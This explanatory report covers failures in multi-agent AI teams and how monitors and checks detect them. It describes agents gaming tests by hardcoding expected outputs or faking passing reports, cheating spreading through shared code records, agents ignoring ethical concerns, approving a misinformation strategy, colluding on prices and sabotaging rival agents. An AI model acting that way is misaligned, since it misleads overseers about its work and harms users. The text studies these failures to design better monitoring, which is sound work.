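Telling the models about the rule and showing them each other's estimates helped only partly. In 20 such cases, the average distance from a consistent set of probabilities fell from 0.519 to 0.298, but it rose in three of them. A simple calculation using all the estimates corrects the total exactly. In the example, it subtracts (2.50 − 1)/4 = 0.375 from each estimate. A planning model that could keep questioning the others also eliminated the error, but it needed nearly seven calls for each possible outcome. Most of Kotawala's tests assigned questions to models at random, so they don't show how often working teams make this error.

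### Identities that collide across a network

Teams that combine data have to decide which names refer to the same thing. Suppose three conference organisers use different vocabularies, and the first distinguishes "author" from "author of a paper". One agent links "author" in the first vocabulary to "writer" in the second. Another links "writer" to "contributor" in the third, and a third links "contributor" to "author of a paper" in the first. Each link looks reasonable, but together they make "author" and "author of a paper" the same thing.

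Heng looked for such collisions in public results from programs that match vocabularies. Of 45 complete networks from 2018 to 2024, 23 contained at least one collision that no pairwise check could detect. A collision suggests a mistake but doesn't prove one. In the 2025 results, 42% of the links involved in collisions were missing from the experts' reference list, compared with 27% of the other links.

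Heng then had language-model agents choose the links in 40 tasks built from these networks. The table includes the F1 score, which combines the share of chosen links that are correct with the share of correct links that the agents found. A perfect score is 1.

| Set-up | Tasks with a hidden collision | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| One agent sees all the vocabularies | 0 of 40 | 0.803 |
| A separate agent for each pair, no check | 9 of 40 | 0.796 |
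| The same, with a pairwise check | 9 of 40 | 0.796 |
| The same, with a check on the whole network | 0 of 40 | 0.774 |

The pairwise check never raised an alarm. The network check found all nine collisions and raised no false alarms in 20 further tasks without collisions. The quality of the links fell because the harness reported each collision to every agent with a link in the chain, and each agent removed its own link. The agents removed 47 links to resolve the nine collisions, although removing one well-chosen link per collision would have been enough. Finding the smallest repair can be very hard in a large network, but asking one agent to choose a link to remove might have avoided much of this damage.

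A single agent with a full view did best on both measures, so a network check is mainly useful when the data is too large or too private for one agent to see. We also can't infer much about ordinary work from the rate of 9 in 40, because Heng selected tasks that already contained a potential conflict.

### A change undone after the check

A check on the whole team can still miss a failure if it runs at the wrong time. Heng tested this on τ²-bench Telecom, a benchmark in which a simulated customer controls a phone and an assistant controls the customer's account. Suppose the assistant turns roaming on and something later turns it off. A check that runs when the assistant turns roaming on will pass, and nothing prompts the assistant to check again.

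Heng silently reversed a completed change in three tasks, with five runs of each. The average score was 0.00 without checks, 0.07 with checks at the time of each call, and 1.00 with a harness that kept testing whether the change was still in place. The harness sent the assistant one notice, and the assistant redid the change in all 15 runs.

In ten other runs, a figure changed after the assistant had read it, like the travel date in Khan's example. The checks at call time let the assistant act on the old figure every time, and the harness always prevented it. The benchmark gave both set-ups full marks, so its scores did not show the difference.

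Heng introduced all these failures deliberately, so the results don't show how often they happen. They also don't show that a team needs Heng's particular harness. In seven other tasks, the change broke a rule that an ordinary check could test at call time, and both set-ups prevented every violation and averaged 0.86. Heng's harness also only matched a program that tracks which version of a source each file came from, and a standard method for making the parts of an aircraft design agree. Heng had predicted these ties, and expects any program that keeps comparing a completed change with the current state to match the harness on the undone changes too. A team that already has such a program would gain nothing from adding a second.

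## Teams in which every agent agrees and the result is wrong

When all three helicopter pilots missed the way-point, they stayed together, so their relationship monitor correctly reported no failure in the relationship between them. Any team whose members share a mistake can fail this way. A monitor that compares agents relies on their agreement as evidence that they are right, but agreement is good evidence only if the agents make mistakes independently.

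Suppose two agents answer the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions and each gets 100 wrong, and a monitor raises an alarm whenever they disagree. If they are both wrong on 60 of the same questions, the monitor can expose at most 40 of each agent's 100 errors. The 60 shared errors, on 6% of all questions, raise no alarm. When the agents do disagree, someone still has to find out which one is right.

The two agents agree on 920 answers, of which 860 are right and 60 wrong. An agreed answer therefore has a 6.5% chance of being wrong, not much better than the 10% for one agent alone. If the agents erred independently, they would share only about 10 errors, and an agreed answer would be wrong 1.2% of the time.

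Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula. If the agents' error rates are p₁ and p₂ and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the share of answers that both get wrong is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

In the example this is 0.01 + 0.09ρ, which equals 0.06 when ρ is about 0.56.

### How often language models share mistakes

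Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.56 among GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 when the models judged which of two responses was better. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

Adding more judges helps less than their number suggests. For n judges with an average error correlation of ρ, Hossain and colleagues calculate the number of independent judges that would provide as much statistical information as

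n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

The main group had ten judges, five open-weight models with two prompts each. Their average correlation was 0.21, for which the formula gives 3.5.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), an earlier and much larger comparison of more than 350 models, used a different measure: how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On one set of multiple-choice questions, they did so 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. The 60% in the example also counts cases where the second agent is right, so the two figures aren't comparable. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

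On questions about Colombian law, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but there was no way to tell from the votes which one.

Measuring correlation between pairs can also hide the worst cases. Suppose two groups of three models each answer four yes-or-no questions:

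| Question | Models that are wrong in group 1 | Models that are wrong in group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and B | A, B and C |
| 2 | A and C | A |
| 3 | B and C | B |
| 4 | none | C |

In both groups, each model makes two errors and each pair errs together once, so the pairwise correlations are identical. In group 1, the models disagree whenever any of them is wrong. In group 2, all three agree on the wrong answer to question 1, so no monitor can detect that error by comparing them.

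*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that pairwise correlation can't determine how often a whole group fails together, and measures how often that happened with 67 models from 21 providers. For 17 of the 330 maths problems (5.2%), all 67 models gave a wrong answer, so no method of choosing among their answers could have got those problems right. The estimate is rough because it rests on only 17 problems, and some of the models were small.

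### Cheating that spreads through a team

Agents can also pick up a mistake from each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied agents that passed an automated check by exploiting a flaw in it, a behavior called reward hacking. The 17 experiments covered six frontier models and about 20,000 agents, and Vaid registered each experiment's design and predictions in advance.

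Each agent received a programming problem with a set of visible tests, one of which was wrong. Suppose the task is to add two numbers, and one test expects 2 + 3 to be 6, so a correct program fails it. Under the instructions, agents could not write code for particular test inputs, and had to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An honest agent could report the faulty test or submit a correct program that failed it, while a cheating agent could add a line that returned 6 for the inputs 2 and 3.

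In the team experiments, agents could also open a shared record of the code their teammates had submitted. In most of these experiments, the record labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it did not.

When agents using GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams of 4 and 16, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced this increase to a sentence in the team's instructions explaining that code would count as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

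The teams in that experiment produced their own cheats, so part of the difference may come from problems that made cheating more tempting. Vaid avoided this in another experiment by planting the accepted cheats:

| Model | No accepted cheat in the record | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% cheated | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat.

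When agents read each other's work, their errors can be far more correlated than when they work apart. If two agents each cheat 7% of the time independently, both cheat in 0.5% of cases. If the second agent instead sees the first one's accepted code and copies 94% of its cheats, both cheat in at least 6.6% of cases.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, with no labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents submitted honest code. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds when the honest agents said nothing, but reached only 12% when they warned the others about the faulty test. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

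### Which relationship check would have raised an alarm

Few relationship checks would have detected the cheating, and one would have blamed the wrong agent:

| Check | If every agent cheats | If one agent stays honest |
|---|---|---|
| All programs give the same outputs | pass | alarm, but without showing who is right |
| The team accepts only code that passed the tests | pass | pass |
| Agents in the same role behave alike | pass | flags the honest agent |
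| The team accepts no code while a report of a faulty test is unresolved | pass | alarm, if the honest agent reports the test |

The third check fails in the same way as majority rule in a swarm where most of the robots are stuck. The fourth check is the most useful, but it works only if at least one agent reports the problem. If four agents have all seen a cheat accepted and each cheats with a probability of 94%, all four cheat 78% of the time, even if they decide independently.

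After an honest agent posted a warning, 82% of agents copied a cheat that the record labelled as accepted, compared with 20% when the cheat was unlabelled. A harness should therefore wait to label work as accepted until someone has resolved any warning about it.

Rejecting a cheat isn't enough to stop other agents from cheating if they can still read it. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw these cheats also cheated. Removing rejected cheats from the record might help, but Vaid did not test this.

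Cheating can also pass between models from different companies. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained small open-weight models that learned to cheat, for instance by adding a file that reported failed tests as passes. After being shown ten programs from one of these models, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 85% of its own submissions, Claude Opus 5 in 17% and GPT-5.5 in less than 1%. In Vaid's results, the Claude model was the one that resisted, so the company that made a model doesn't reliably predict whether it will copy a cheat.

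Hu and colleagues also worked out when cheating grows as agents pass on their work. Suppose a small fraction x of the programs in circulation are cheats, and each agent sees k programs. About kx of the agents see a cheat, and each of these copies it with probability θ. If agents solve a share u of the tasks honestly, the next fraction of cheats is about

(kθ / u) × x.

With k = 5 and θ = 0.05, the fraction halves at each step if agents can solve half the tasks, but grows by a factor of 2.5 if they can solve only a tenth, because hard tasks yield few honest solutions to dilute the cheating ones.

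### Teams that lose a constraint or a fact

A team can also go wrong because each member leaves the same concern to somebody else. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 12 tasks to single agents and to teams built from the same model. Ten tasks were to write business proposals and two were to write software. In every task, the business goal conflicted with ethical behaviour.

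With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better than single agents on the business goals and worse on ethics. People who rated 74 of the proposals gave the single agents an average ethics score of 0.72 out of 1 and the teams 0.38. Single agents refused more tasks, which raised their scores, but 78% of the gap in the automatic ethics scores remained when Shen and colleagues excluded refusals.

The teams' managers divided the work into narrow sub-tasks, and agents tended to drop any constraint that their sub-task did not mention. For a news recommendation system, single agents mostly combined a language model with fixed safeguards against misinformation, while the teams almost always left the safeguards out. In one run, an agent asked a teammate to approve a strategy that maximised misinformation. Although its own algorithm was more balanced, the teammate approved the strategy, so the run would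 have passed a check for a recorded approval.

In the consulting teams, agents ignored and stopped emailing colleagues who raised ethical concerns. A harness could require an answer to every concern before the team delivers its proposal. But if the client's request doesn't include an ethical limit, checking that the sub-tasks cover the whole request won't reveal that the limit is missing.

The gap depends on the model and the task. With Claude Opus 4.5, the teams' ethics penalty fell from 0.48 to 0.05 in the consulting tasks and from 0.15 to 0.01 in a hospital treatment task, but stayed at 0.14 for news recommendations. The two GPT models showed no consistent gap.

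Anthropic's experiments show that a group can also fail to use what its members know. Four Claude agents had to choose between two options, such as two properties to buy. The facts they all shared favoured the wrong option, while the facts that favoured the right one were each known to only one agent. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, but groups using other Claude models did so only 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time.

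This failure resembles the premature consensus in debates, and comparing the final votes would not reveal it. A harness could instead check that every agent has shared its documents before anyone votes, but the agents would still have to judge which documents to believe. In another Anthropic experiment, one of four sources lied. Mythos 5 made the right decision about 85% of the time, but the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62% as the source lied more often.

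Sometimes the agreement itself is the failure. In a pricing game, competing sellers with a private channel agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Even without the channel, they matched each other's prices to the penny. A collusion monitor would have to treat matching prices as suspicious, as the soccer monitor treated matching plans, but honest competition can also make prices match.

### A specification that every agent satisfies

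A wrong or outdated specification creates the same problem, because it gives every agent the same mistake. Suppose the plan for the online shop sets sales tax at 8%, but the rate rose to 9% last month. Both coders work from the latest plan, their interfaces match, each file has one writer, and the deployer uses the version the reviewer approved. Every relationship holds, and every agent's tests pass because they also use 8%. The shop still collects $1 too little on each $100 order.

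A computer-checked proof still depends on someone stating the problem correctly. A comment under *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) points out that formal verification shows whether a program meets its specification, but not whether the specification is right. In a discussion in the Zulip Chat Archive (2026), Tomas Skrivan wrote that he thought one formal statement of the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about fluid flow, was wrong. If he is right, a proof checker could accept a valid proof that does not answer the original question.

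Instructions that are each reasonable alone can also conflict with one another. Anthropic told three agents to rewrite the same software, each in a different programming language, and did not tell them about each other. Agents locked each other out and wrote programs to stop their rivals' work, although 98% of the Mythos 5 runs eventually ended in a truce. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to hold a performance contest, and the losers abandoned their instructions. This resolved the conflict but left two of the three assignments undone.

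An outdated specification is easier to catch than one that was wrong from the start, because the harness can record where the tax rate came from and keep comparing the plan with that source. If the planner misunderstood what the shop's owner wanted, only the owner or a record of the original request can reveal the mistake.

### Evidence from outside the team

One remedy is to tie at least one relationship to something the agents don't control, such as a hidden test or the actual state of a system. If a hidden test caught 80% of the 60 wrong answers that the two agents agreed on, 12 would remain.

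The outside evidence must be correct, and agents must not be able to tailor their work to it. Vaid's visible tests also came from outside the team, but one was wrong and the agents could read it. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests. In the addition example, these tests would have to include 2 + 3 with the correct answer, because the cheating program may add all other numbers correctly.

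Hu and colleagues used a stricter test program that ran each submission separately and compared the outputs itself. This blocked all three tricks they studied, including the file that changed the test report, but the test program could still pass a submission that contained the expected answers.

Some shared errors can be detected without knowing the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues showed models pairs of claims of which exactly one was true, such as "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72". If two models each accept both claims, they must share an error. With a correction for the models' tendency to say yes, this check caught 30% to 78% of the shared errors in their written answers, depending on the dataset. It misses cases where both models confidently accept the false claim and reject the true one.

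### Different models for different roles

Another remedy is to use different models for agents that check each other. Gorbett and colleagues tested this on 15 open-weight models, using small classifiers that read each model's internal activity to determine whether it treated a claim as true. On average, the second model in a pair exposed only 39% to 43% of the better model's errors. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other type, that share rose slightly.

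A more independent checker can be worse overall if it makes more errors. In the opening example, the formula gives a drop in wrong, agreed answers from 6% to 5.1% when the correlation is lowered by 0.1. If the new model also errs 15% of the time instead of 10%, the figure rises from 6% to 6.4%.

Hossain and colleagues found that strong and weak models err more independently of each other than strong models from different companies do. Frontier and open-weight judges had an error correlation of only 0.07. Adding five open-weight judges to six frontier ones raised the number of equivalent independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. On the same test, however, the mixed group's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, while GPT, Claude and Grok alone reached 93.3%.

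A verifier's performance depends on what it sees as well as which model it uses. Separate verifiers blocked most of the cheats in Hu and colleagues' experiments, but most verifiers let more cheats through when they could see that the code had passed the faulty test program. They also rejected some genuine solutions. A verifier should therefore form its own judgement before it sees the test result or a teammate's approval.

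### Checking the goal as well

Teams also need goal checks, which test whether the finished work serves its purpose. Shen and colleagues ran each completed program on new data and counted the misinformation it recommended or the cases of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) it missed. They found harm from programs that the teams had approved. For the shop, a goal check could place a test order and compare the tax with the official rate rather than with the plan.

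Goal checks can't replace relationship checks, because they often come late and don't show where the work went wrong. They can also leave out part of the goal. In the news task, articles with misinformation attracted more views, so judging the systems by views alone would have ranked the teams' systems above the safer ones that single agents built.
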